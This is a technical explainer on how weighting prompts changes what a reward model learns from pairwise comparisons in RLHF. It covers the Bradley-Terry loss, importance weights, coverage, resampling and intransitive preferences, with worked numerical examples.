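# Weighting prompts when training reward models from comparisons

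## Reward models, comparisons and the average over prompts

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt (the input to a language model) and a response to it, and returns a single number, the reward. Developers fit the network to people's choices between responses, then use its rewards to train a language model towards responses that people would choose. Fitting minimizes a loss, which measures how badly the rewards predict people's choices. The loss is averaged over prompts, so the mix of prompts in the data influences what the reward model learns. A developer who wants a different mix can multiply the loss on each prompt x by a weight w(x) instead of collecting new data. The structure of the loss determines what these weights can change.

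### How developers train and use a reward model

Most reward models are used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they optimize the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

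In the second step, the language model generates several candidate responses to each prompt in a set. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes a version in which the developers draw two of these at random. A person picks the better one, on criteria such as clarity, relevance and accuracy. The prompt, the two responses and the label recording the choice make up one comparison. Some datasets instead contain ratings of each response on a scale, but *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that a preference is often far easier to give than a calibrated score.

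The network that learns from these comparisons is usually a language model with a different final layer. An ordinary language model turns its internal representation of a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). A reward model instead uses a linear layer to convert the representation at the last token of the response into one number. For example, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) starts from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open model with about nine billion parameters, and trains it on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a collection of comparisons.

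A reward model is trained on pairs of responses, but the finished model scores one response at a time. A developer can use it to score many responses to a prompt and keep the best (best-of-N sampling), or use the score as the reward at the end of each response in reinforcement learning. The prompts at this stage may come from a different distribution than the prompts in the comparisons. For example, a reward model fitted mostly to questions about code may be used to score poems.

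### The Bradley-Terry loss

Fitting rewards to choices requires a rule that turns rewards into probabilities of choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a reward r(x, y), for response y to prompt x, the rule becomes

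$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so equal rewards amount to a coin toss. The Bradley-Terry loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, it is

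$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as "logistic regression on reward differences". It treats the rule as a local approximation to a more complicated feedback process, useful because it gives a simple loss.

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the reward model gives 1.2 to the first response and 0.4 to the second. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person prefers the first response. If the annotator picks the first, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator picks the second, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, and the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the reward difference equals the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator did not make. That is 0.31 in the first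 case and 0.69 in the second, so the gradient is larger when the model gave the annotator's choice a lower probability.

Annotators also disagree with each other. Suppose 75% of them would pick the first response. At a reward difference of 0.8, the average loss is 0.75 × 0.371 + 0.25 × 1.171 = 0.571. The lowest possible average loss is 0.562, at a difference of ln 3 (about 1.10), where σ equals 0.75. No reward brings the average loss to zero, because no reward can predict each person's choice when people differ.

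### An average inside an average

A dataset covers many prompts. Textbooks usually write the loss as one expectation over triples of prompt, chosen response and rejected response, but for the study of prompt weights it helps to split that expectation in two:

$$L(r)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\ell_x(r)\big], \qquad \ell_x(r)=\mathbb{E}_{(y^+,y^-)\mid x}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

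The inner average, ℓ_x(r), is the loss on a single prompt, averaged over the pairs of responses that developers would sample for that prompt and the labels that people would give them, as in the calculation with the 75% of annotators. The outer average is over prompts, each weighted by its probability under the training distribution p(x).

If 90% of the prompts concern code and 10% concern poetry, then L(r) is 0.9 times the average loss on code plus 0.1 times the average loss on poetry. A change to the network that lowers the code loss by 0.01 and raises the poetry loss by 0.08 reduces L(r), since the code term falls by 0.009 and the poetry term rises by 0.008. With equal shares, the same change would increase L(r) by 0.035. A weight w(x) multiplies ℓ_x(r) as a whole, so it changes only the average over prompts and not the responses or labels inside ℓ_x(r).

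L(r) is the expected loss, the value that unlimited data would give. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the distribution in hand. Developers have a dataset of n comparisons, and they minimize the empirical loss

$$L_n(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Wang and colleagues define both the expected and the empirical loss, and take the expected loss over whatever distribution the Skywork data came from. Some works, including *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), write the empirical loss as a sum without dividing by n, which doesn't change the reward that minimizes it. In the empirical loss, the outer average weights each prompt by its share of the comparisons, so a prompt with four comparisons has four times the influence of a prompt with one.

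The empirical loss can fall while the expected loss rises. Suppose the dataset holds just one comparison on the sky prompt, in which the annotator picked the first response. The empirical loss on it keeps falling as the reward difference grows, and reaches 0.05 at a difference of 3. By then the expected loss on the same pair, where 75% of annotators prefer the first response, has risen from its minimum of 0.56 to 0.80. A large network has enough parameters to fit individual labels in this way. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to make only one pass through the data, to avoid such overfitting.

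### What comparisons leave open

Add 100 to both rewards in the example. The scores are now 101.2 and 100.4, the difference is still 0.8, and the loss has not moved. The same holds if the added amount varies from prompt to prompt. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone, say +100 for every poem and −3 for every piece of code, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

$$r'(x,y^+)-r'(x,y^-)=r(x,y^+)+c(x)-r(x,y^-)-c(x)=r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-).$$

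Every comparison has the same loss under r′ as under r, so ℓ_x(r′) = ℓ_x(r) for every prompt, and both the expected and the empirical loss are unchanged. Chen and colleagues state that the reward is "only identifiable up to a prompt-dependent global shift". Introductory accounts often mention only the weaker fact that a single constant can be added to every reward. Comparisons determine the differences between rewards within a prompt, but not the level of one prompt's rewards relative to another's.

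Annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so the data gives no basis for comparing rewards across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, makes the same point about whole domains: if a dataset compares poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code, it gives no basis for comparing the rewards of poems with those of code.

Prompt weights do not fix this. Since ℓ_x(r′) = ℓ_x(r), we also have w(x)ℓ_x(r′) = w(x)ℓ_x(r) for any weight w(x), so the weighted loss does not depend on the levels either. If a developer wants a reward of 2 on a poem to mean the same quality as a reward of 2 on a piece of code, giving poems more weight will not achieve that.

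A trained network still outputs some level for each prompt, and in practice these levels are not arbitrary. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in rewards lies between prompts, as opposed to between responses to the same prompt. On the validation part of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six released reward models and about zero for the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where the human ratings do differ by prompt, the models' levels carried useful information. The researchers selected the 30% of responses with the highest scores across all prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score an estimate of its prompt's average. The subtraction lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the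 models had been trained on ratings, which carry information about levels, but the other three had been trained on pairwise preferences.

A likely explanation is that the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. If it learns from comparisons that factual errors deserve a lower reward, it will probably give low rewards to every response on a prompt where all of them contain errors. The reward levels then depend on the form of the network and on what it has learned about differences between responses. Reweighting the prompts may shift these levels as a side effect, but no term in the loss moves them towards the right values.

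Ratings can supply such a term. When a reward model learns by regression on ratings, its squared error on a prompt splits into an error in the differences between responses and an error in the prompt's average, and the second part penalizes a wrong level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models with and without that second part. At the larger of their two model sizes, 1.7 billion parameters, including it raised the mean rating of the 30% of responses scored highest across prompts by 0.118 points. The model without it ranked responses within a prompt slightly better, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly against 75.3%. Xiao and Zhu describe a different remedy, a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison. This settles the level by convention, keeping each pair's rewards centred near zero, but gives no information about which prompts have better responses.

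How much the missing levels matter depends on the use. They matter when a developer filters a dataset by score, or rejects every response below a fixed threshold. They drop out of best-of-N sampling, which compares responses to a single prompt. They also drop out of the standard objective for reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the language model at the start of this stage. The policy (the language model under training) that maximizes this objective exactly is

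$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies the fraction's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the policy does not change.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. A policy π implies the reward β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), up to a term that depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. DPO fits this reward to comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss and no separate reward model. It has the same outer average over prompts, so experiments that weight prompts in DPO are also relevant to reward models.

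## The weighted loss and the prompt distribution it stands for

With a non-negative prompt weight w(x), the expected loss becomes

$$L_w(r)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[w(x)\,\ell_x(r)\big].$$

In the empirical loss, each comparison's term gets the factor w(x_i). The effect is the same as replacing p with another distribution of prompts.

### An example with two types of prompt

Suppose a dataset contains two types of prompt in equal numbers. Prompts of type A ask for an explanation, and prompts of type B ask for a quick fact. Every comparison pairs a long response with a short one. The reward model has a single parameter θ: it gives the long response a reward of θ and the short one a reward of 0. Annotators choose the longer response in 80% of comparisons on A and in 30% on B, so the losses on the two types are

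$$\ell_A(\theta)=-0.8\ln\sigma(\theta)-0.2\ln\sigma(-\theta),\qquad \ell_B(\theta)=-0.3\ln\sigma(\theta)-0.7\ln\sigma(-\theta).$$

The developer expects to use the reward model on a different mix, the target distribution q, with 20% of prompts from A and 80% from B. Each type's weight is its target share divided by its training share.

| Prompt type | Training share p | Target share q | Weight q/p | Annotators choose the longer response |
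|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 80% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 30% |

At θ = 1, the loss is 0.513 on A and 1.013 on B. The unweighted average is 0.763. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.513 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 1.013 = 0.913, and the average under the target mix is also 0.2 × 0.513 + 0.8 × 1.013 = 0.913. The weighted and target-mix averages are equal at every θ, so they have the same minimum. In this example, that minimum is at a negative θ, while the minimum of the unweighted loss is at a positive θ.

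### The change of distribution

The agreement does not depend on the numbers. Take any non-negative weights whose mean under the training distribution, Z = E_p[w(x)], is positive and finite, and define

$$p_w(x)=\frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{Z}.$$

These values are non-negative and sum to one, so p_w is a distribution over prompts. Then

$$L_w(r)=\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,\ell_x(r)=Z\sum_x p_w(x)\,\ell_x(r)=Z\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_w}\big[\ell_x(r)\big].$$

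Since Z does not depend on r, the reward that minimizes the weighted loss under p also minimizes the ordinary loss under p_w. If w(x) = q(x)/p(x), then w(x)p(x) = q(x) and Z = 1, so the weighted loss equals the loss under q. Statisticians call q(x)/p(x) the importance weight. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same proof with integrals and traces the method to Shimodaira (2000).

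Developers often choose weights without a target distribution in mind, and the identity can also be used to find the distribution those weights imply. If 10% of the prompts concern code and a developer doubles their weight, Z is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, and the weighted loss stands for a mix with 0.2/1.1, or 18%, code. Reaching 20% takes a code weight 2.25 times the weight on everything else, and giving any prompt a weight of zero removes it from the mix.

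Weights that don't match the intended prompt distribution still match some other one. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, proved a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits flexible functions by penalized least squares. Under their conditions, as the data grows, the fitted function approaches the best available approximation to the truth under the distribution the weights correspond to. A developer who estimates the weights badly therefore gets a reward model that fits well, but on a different mix of prompts from the one intended.

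### Coverage

The ratio q(x)/p(x) is defined only when p(x) is positive, so the training distribution must give positive probability to every prompt that has positive probability under the target distribution. This condition is called coverage.

Suppose the target mix is 20% A, 60% B and 20% C, where C is requests for poems, but the training data contains only A and B. The target loss is 0.2ℓ_A + 0.6ℓ_B + 0.2ℓ_C. In the weighted loss, the C term p(C)w(C)ℓ_C is zero for any finite w(C), because p(C) is zero. With the correct ratios for A and B, 0.4 and 1.2, the mean weight is 0.8 and the loss stands for a mix of 25% A and 75% B. The mean weight falls below 1 by the share of the target mix that is missing from the training data, here 20%. The trained model will still output rewards for poems, but it extrapolates them from explanations and quick facts.

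Even when the training distribution covers a kind of prompt, the dataset may contain no examples of it. If one in 100,000 prompts in the distribution asks for a poem, the ratio is well defined, but a dataset of 10,000 independently drawn prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no poem requests.

The remedy is to collect data from the missing region, which for a reward model means comparisons on poems. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) splits the target distribution into the part that the training data covers and the part that it does not. It applies importance weights to the covered part and, for the other part, averages the ordinary loss over validation data from the target.

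Response pairs need coverage as well. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a measure of the distance between the true and predicted preference probabilities, averaged over the prompts and pairs in the data. Pairs that never occur don't affect that average, so even when the model can represent the true preferences, minimizing the loss guarantees the right probabilities only on pairs that the data can contain.

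### The same loss on each prompt

The identity also assumes that ℓ_x is the same under p and q. Kimura and Hino define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of outputs given the inputs unchanged. If the input is the prompt, then for each prompt, the distribution of the language model's responses and people's preferences between them must stay the same.

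Suppose the people who will use the model choose the longer explanation only half the time, whereas the annotators chose it 80% of the time. The weights 0.4 and 1.6 still produce the right shares of A and B, but the loss on A is still lowest when the reward model predicts 80% rather than 50%. Changing the weight on A scales this loss but leaves its minimum at 80%.

Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, separate the ways in which training and deployment can differ. They write a comparison as a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label b that records which response the annotator preferred. Its probability has three factors, and so does the importance weight for the whole comparison:

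$$\frac{q(x,y_1,y_2,b)}{p(x,y_1,y_2,b)}=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{q(y_1,y_2\mid x)}{p(y_1,y_2\mid x)}\cdot\frac{q(b\mid x,y_1,y_2)}{p(b\mid x,y_1,y_2)}.$$

A prompt weight is only the first of the three factors, so it is enough when the other two equal 1. The response-pair factor differs from 1 when the language model changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, correct for a policy that has changed during reinforcement learning, where the prompt and label factors cancel. The label factor differs from 1 when the annotators' preferences don't match those of the people the model is meant to serve. Lodkaew and colleagues estimate a single weight for the whole comparison without assuming which factors have changed, and their experiments include a shift from American to Indian annotators' preferences.

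Suppose a comparison uses a B prompt, where the prompt factor is 1.6, and the deployed model would generate this pair of responses half as often as the model that supplied the training data, so the pair factor is 0.5. Suppose the target users choose the longer response 45% of the time, while the annotators choose it 30% of the time. If the annotator chose the longer response, the label factor is 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 and the full weight is 1.2. If the annotator chose the shorter one, the label factor is 0.55/0.70 = 0.79 and the full weight is 0.63. Two comparisons with the same prompt and the same responses can therefore have different weights, which is impossible if the weight depends only on the prompt.

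### Relative weights and overall scale

Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant scales the loss by that constant but does not move its minimum, so the minimizer depends only on the ratios between the weights. In the running example, the weights 0.4 and 1.6 give the same minimizer as 1 and 4, or 10 and 40.

That is true of the loss on its own, but developers often add a penalty of strength λ on large parameters, as Gogolashvili and colleagues do in their weighted regression. The weights don't multiply this penalty, so multiplying all of them by 10 has the same effect on the minimizer as dividing λ by 10. A developer who switches from weights of 0.4 and 1.6 to weights of 1 and 4 effectively weakens the penalty by a factor of 2.5 without changing λ.

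The scale of the weights also affects the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and moves the parameters by the learning rate times that estimate, so multiplying every weight by ten makes each step ten times as large. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, a study of language-model pretraining, point out that under SGD, weighting a domain is equivalent to giving it a separate learning rate. The equivalence is exact only for SGD.

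Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor in the loss nearly cancels. AdamW applies regularization by shrinking the parameters separately from this division, so the factor still has little effect. Adam with an ordinary squared penalty adds the penalty's gradient to the loss gradient before dividing, so the factor changes the penalty's strength relative to the loss. *Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness* (2022) reports a test on a 110-layer image classifier, with the loss multiplied by 10 and by 100. AdamW behaved almost as before, but with the ordinary penalty, the best learning rate and penalty strength were completely different at each scale.

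A simple precaution is to keep the mean weight at 1, so that settings tuned without weights remain reasonable. Exact density ratios have mean 1 under p whenever coverage holds. Li, Zhang and colleagues rescale their weights to the same mean, using running estimates of each domain's share of the data. Rescaling within each batch is riskier. In a batch with one comparison, dividing the weight by the batch mean gives 1, so the weighting has no effect. Other small batches have a milder form of this problem.

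### Weighting and resampling

A developer can also change how often training draws each prompt instead of weighting the loss. Sampling comparisons with replacement, with probability proportional to w(x), produces batches with 20% A and 80% B on average. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that the two methods have the same expected loss and expected gradient, but the variance of the gradient differs.

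In the running example, the variance of the gradient at θ = 0 is 0.24 with resampling and 0.33 with weighting. The gradient from one comparison, before weighting, is −0.5 if the annotator chose the longer response and +0.5 otherwise. Under the target mix, annotators choose the longer response 40% of the time, so the mean gradient is 0.1 for both methods. With resampling, the squared gradient is always 0.25, so the variance is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. With weighting, the squared gradient is 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04 on A and 0.25 × 1.6² = 0.64 on B. These average to 0.34, so the variance is 0.34 − 0.01 = 0.33.

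Larger weights can make training unstable. An and colleagues constructed a loss with two minima, one for each group of examples. The group with the better minimum made up 60% of the target but only 10% of the sample, so its weight was 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, each draw from this group moved the parameter by three times its distance from the minimum, which left it twice as far away on the other side. After a few such draws, the parameter moved to the worse minimum. With resampling at the same learning rate, it stayed near the better one. A small enough learning rate removes this instability but slows training.

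Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, found the same difference in machine translation. They trained models to translate English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and into Romanian, with 600,000. The variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with resampling, and resampling converged faster. Given enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss. But when French replaced Czech, heavy resampling made the model overfit the Romanian data before it had finished learning French.

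Li, Xu and colleagues also state a theorem that resampling never has higher variance than weighting. The formula of An and colleagues shows that the theorem needs some restriction on the gradients. If each group has a single gradient, g_A or g_B, the mean squared gradient in the running example is 0.2g_A² + 0.8g_B² with resampling and 0.08g_A² + 1.28g_B² with weighting. Weighting then has lower variance whenever the gradient on A is more than twice as large as the gradient on B.

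The main drawback of resampling for reward models is that drawing B prompts more often repeats some of them, which gives up the protection of a single pass through the data. Discarding A prompts avoids the repeats but wastes labels. If the developer has 10,000 comparisons, half on each type, they could keep all 5,000 on B but only 1,250 on A, whereas weighting uses each of the 10,000 once.

In *Beyond Data Schedule*, weighting did better than changing the mix in one case. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7 to 38.6, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 31.4 to 32.3. A change of target distribution cannot explain both gains, because at the minimum of a weighted loss with positive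 weights on both domains, no other parameters lower one domain's loss without raising the other's. The improvement must come from the course of training, or from differences between the loss and the benchmark scores. Since most of these results come from single pretraining runs, they are weak evidence about reward models, but they show that weights can act through the optimizer as well as the objective.

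### Other weights in preference learning

A prompt weight multiplies the loss on every comparison for a prompt by the same number. Many methods that weight a preference loss can give two comparisons on the same prompt different numbers, so they are not prompt weights. Their weights may change which reward differences fit that prompt best, as well as how much the prompt counts.

The Scaled Bradley-Terry loss, a common example, multiplies the loss on each comparison by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly the annotator prefers the chosen response. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer one response and 40% strongly prefer the other. The ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives the first response a 60% chance of winning. With weights of 1 and 3, the shares become 0.6 and 1.2, and the best prediction for the first response drops to 33%, so the model favours the response that most annotators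 rejected. A prompt weight would have left the best prediction at 60%.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) introduced this loss and argues that it reduces the influence of annotation errors because these are more common among slight preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses it to train reward models with 70 billion parameters. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that the multipliers are not based on a model of how people assign preference strengths. Without such a model, the fitted reward difference can no longer be clearly interpreted as a preference probability. The loss also shifts the mix of prompts towards those on which annotators express strong preferences.

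Weighting annotators has a similar effect. Counting an expert's labels twice changes whose preferences ℓ_x averages, and if the expert labelled mostly code, it also raises the share of code prompts. Wang and colleagues weight each training pair individually to reduce a reward model's reliance on superficial cues, so their weights can also differ between comparisons on one prompt.

"Prompt weighting" has a separate meaning in reinforcement learning, where the weight multiplies a prompt's contribution to the policy update. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study tasks in which a program marks each response right or wrong. If the policy solves a prompt with probability ρ, the common algorithm GRPO in effect gives that prompt a weight of √(ρ(1−ρ)), which is largest at ρ = 0.5 and is zero when every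 response fails. Heckel and colleagues instead give more weight to prompts with low success rates. On arithmetic puzzles, their weights raised a model's success rate from about 2.5% to about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO. They saw no meaningful difference for models that already solved 30% or 40% of their problems.

These weights change as the policy improves, so they do not represent a fixed distribution of prompts. They also apply after the reward model has been trained. The weights in the reward model's loss do not determine how reinforcement learning averages over prompts, so a developer can fit a reward model with weights of 0.4 on A and 1.6 on B, then train the policy on equal numbers of A and B prompts.

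## When prompt weights change the learned reward

A weighted loss represents a different mix of prompts, but its minimum may not move. In the running example, weights of 0.4 on A and 1.6 on B moved the minimum from a positive θ to a negative one, because a single parameter determined the rewards for both types of prompt. Some other reward models would have learned the same reward with or without the weights. If the developer has unlimited comparisons and training finds the exact minimum of the loss, the effect of the weights depends on whether the model can reproduce people's preferences and whether its rewards on one prompt constrain its rewards on another.

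### The loss as a distance between preferences

Take one prompt x and two responses to it, y and y′. Let ω be the probability that a person prefers y, and let s = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) be the model's prediction of that probability. The average loss on this pair splits into two parts:

$$-\omega\ln s-(1-\omega)\ln(1-s)=\underbrace{-\omega\ln\omega-(1-\omega)\ln(1-\omega)}_{H(\omega)}+\underbrace{\omega\ln\frac{\omega}{s}+(1-\omega)\ln\frac{1-\omega}{1-s}}_{\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,s)}.$$

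H(ω) is the entropy of the label, the loss that remains even when the prediction is exact. KL(ω‖s) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when s equals ω and positive otherwise. In the blue sky example, 75% of annotators prefer the first response and the model predicts 69%. The entropy is 0.562 and the divergence is 0.009, which add up to the average loss of 0.571.

KL divergence is also the measure of distance in the result of Pukdee and colleagues on the Bradley-Terry loss. With the average over prompts written separately from the average over pairs, their result is

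$$L(r)=C+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[D_x(r)\big],\qquad D_x(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\mid x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,s)\big].$$

The constant C is the average entropy, which does not depend on r. A prompt weight multiplies both parts of the loss on its prompt, so the weighted loss is

$$L_w(r)=C_w+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[w(x)\,D_x(r)\big].$$

With weights, the constant becomes C_w, the weighted average entropy, which still does not depend on r. Minimizing the weighted loss therefore means finding the reward whose predicted preferences have the smallest weighted average divergence from people's preferences. Training projects the true preferences onto the set that the model can express, and the weights help define which preferences in that set are closest.

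Pukdee and colleagues checked the unweighted result on synthetic data. They constructed preferences that no reward can reproduce but for which they knew the closest reward in advance. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the root-mean-square error between the learned reward and the closest reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell only to 0.066, compared with 0.028 when a reward could reproduce the preferences.

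The condition for a minimum shows where the weights enter. The derivative of the loss on one pair with respect to the reward difference is s − ω, the error in the predicted probability. For a model with parameters θ, the minimum therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[w(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\mid x}\big[(s-\omega)\,\nabla_\theta\big(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y')\big)\big]\Big]=0.$$

This equation can hold because every error is zero, because the errors cancel within each prompt, or because errors on some prompts cancel errors on others. The weights affect the solution only in the last case.

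### When the model can reproduce every preference

Suppose the model is well-specified, meaning some setting of its parameters gives s = ω for every pair on every prompt. At that setting, D_x is zero on every prompt, so its weighted average is also zero. KL divergence is never negative, so no other reward has a lower loss. If the weights are positive, any reward that minimizes the loss must also have zero divergence on every pair the data can contain. All minimizers therefore predict the same preference probabilities on those pairs, whether the weights on A and B are 1 and 1, 0.4 and 1.6, or 1 and 1,000. Pukdee and colleagues prove the unweighted version of this result.

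The rewards themselves can still differ by a function c(x) of the prompt. They can differ by more if the comparisons on a prompt fall into separate groups. For example, if annotators compare response 1 with response 2 and response 3 with response 4, but never compare across these pairs, the data determines only the reward difference within each pair. Positive prompt weights don't change this ambiguity, but a weight of zero increases it by removing the prompt from the loss.

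A difference between the training mix and the target mix is therefore not in itself a reason to weight prompts. If the model is well-specified and the training data covers the target mix, the unweighted loss already leads to the right preferences on that mix. With limited data, weights can then make the learned reward less accurate by increasing its variance.

### When each prompt has its own rewards

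Now suppose the model can set the rewards on each prompt freely, as if it stored them in a table with one row per prompt. The minimum of the weighted loss then splits into separate problems:

$$\min_r\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,D_x(r)=\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,\min_{r(x,\cdot)}D_x(r).$$

Multiplying a prompt's loss term by a positive weight does not move that term's minimum, so prompt weights have no effect on the learned reward. This holds even when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model and no reward can reproduce them.

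*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test for whether a reward can reproduce the preferences on a prompt. The test adds up the log odds, ln(ω/(1 − ω)), around each cycle of responses, where ω is the probability that a response is preferred to the next one in the cycle. A reward can reproduce the preferences if and only if every such sum is zero. For example, if 73% of people prefer response 1 to response 2, and 73% prefer response 2 to response 3, both log odds are about 1. A reward can reproduce these preferences only if the log odds of preferring response 1 to response 3 are about 2, which means that about 88% prefer response 1 to response 3.

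*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that fails this test. Three people rank three responses, one in the order 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the third 1, 2, 3. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. The log odds around the cycle sum to 3 ln 2, or 2.08. If the data contains the three pairs equally often, the best reward gives all three responses the same score. Its loss is 0.693, while the entropy of the labels is 0.637. Multiplying this prompt's weight by ten multiplies both numbers by ten, and equal scores are still best.

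The distribution of responses can change the learned reward. Munos and colleagues consider comparisons in which a language model π generates both responses. They prove that the best Bradley-Terry reward matches each response's average win rate against π. They then show that if the preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, changing the distribution over the same responses changes the differences between their rewards.

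In the three-person example, suppose π generates response 1 half the time and responses 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each. Response 3 usually beats response 1, so its average win rate is 54%, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The best rewards are then 0.17 for response 3, 0 for response 1 and −0.17 for response 2. If π instead generates response 2 half the time and the others a quarter each, response 1 gets the highest reward and response 3 the lowest. This reverses the order of responses 1 and 3, even though the people and their preferences are the same in both datasets.

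This can happen without a cycle of majorities. In an example of Xing's, about 60% of people prefer response 1 to response 2, 60% prefer 1 to 3, and 88% prefer 2 to 3. Most people prefer response 1 to each of the others, but if the three pairs are equally common, the fitted reward ranks response 2 first because its majority over response 3 is so large. If half of the comparisons are between 1 and 2, and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs, the fitted reward ranks response 1 first.

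Such violations also occur in real data. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, and found cyclic patterns larger than sampling noise could explain. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a reward can reproduce the preferences if the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. They warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for datasets in which someone edits a bad response to make a good one, since the two are then closely related.

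Weighting pairs or individual comparisons can therefore change what even a fully flexible reward model learns, while weighting prompts cannot. Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts ω directly. If the preference model is flexible enough, what it learns does not depend on how often each pair occurs. Prompt weights would still affect what it learns if it had to share parameters between prompts that it could not fit together.

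### When prompts share parameters

Prompt weights change the learned reward when the network cannot fit all the prompts at once, so that a better fit on some means a worse fit on others. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, but this alone does not make the weights matter, since a well-specified network can share parameters and still fit every preference.

In the running example, the reward difference between a long and a short response is θ on every prompt, so the prediction is σ(θ) for both types. The gradient condition becomes

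$$\sigma(\theta)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[w(x)\,\omega(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[w(x)]},$$

where ω(x) is the probability that an annotator chooses the longer response. The prediction equals the weighted average preference for length. Without weights, this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so θ = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, so θ = ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41. The unweighted model gives longer responses higher rewards on every prompt, and the weighted model gives them lower rewards on every prompt.

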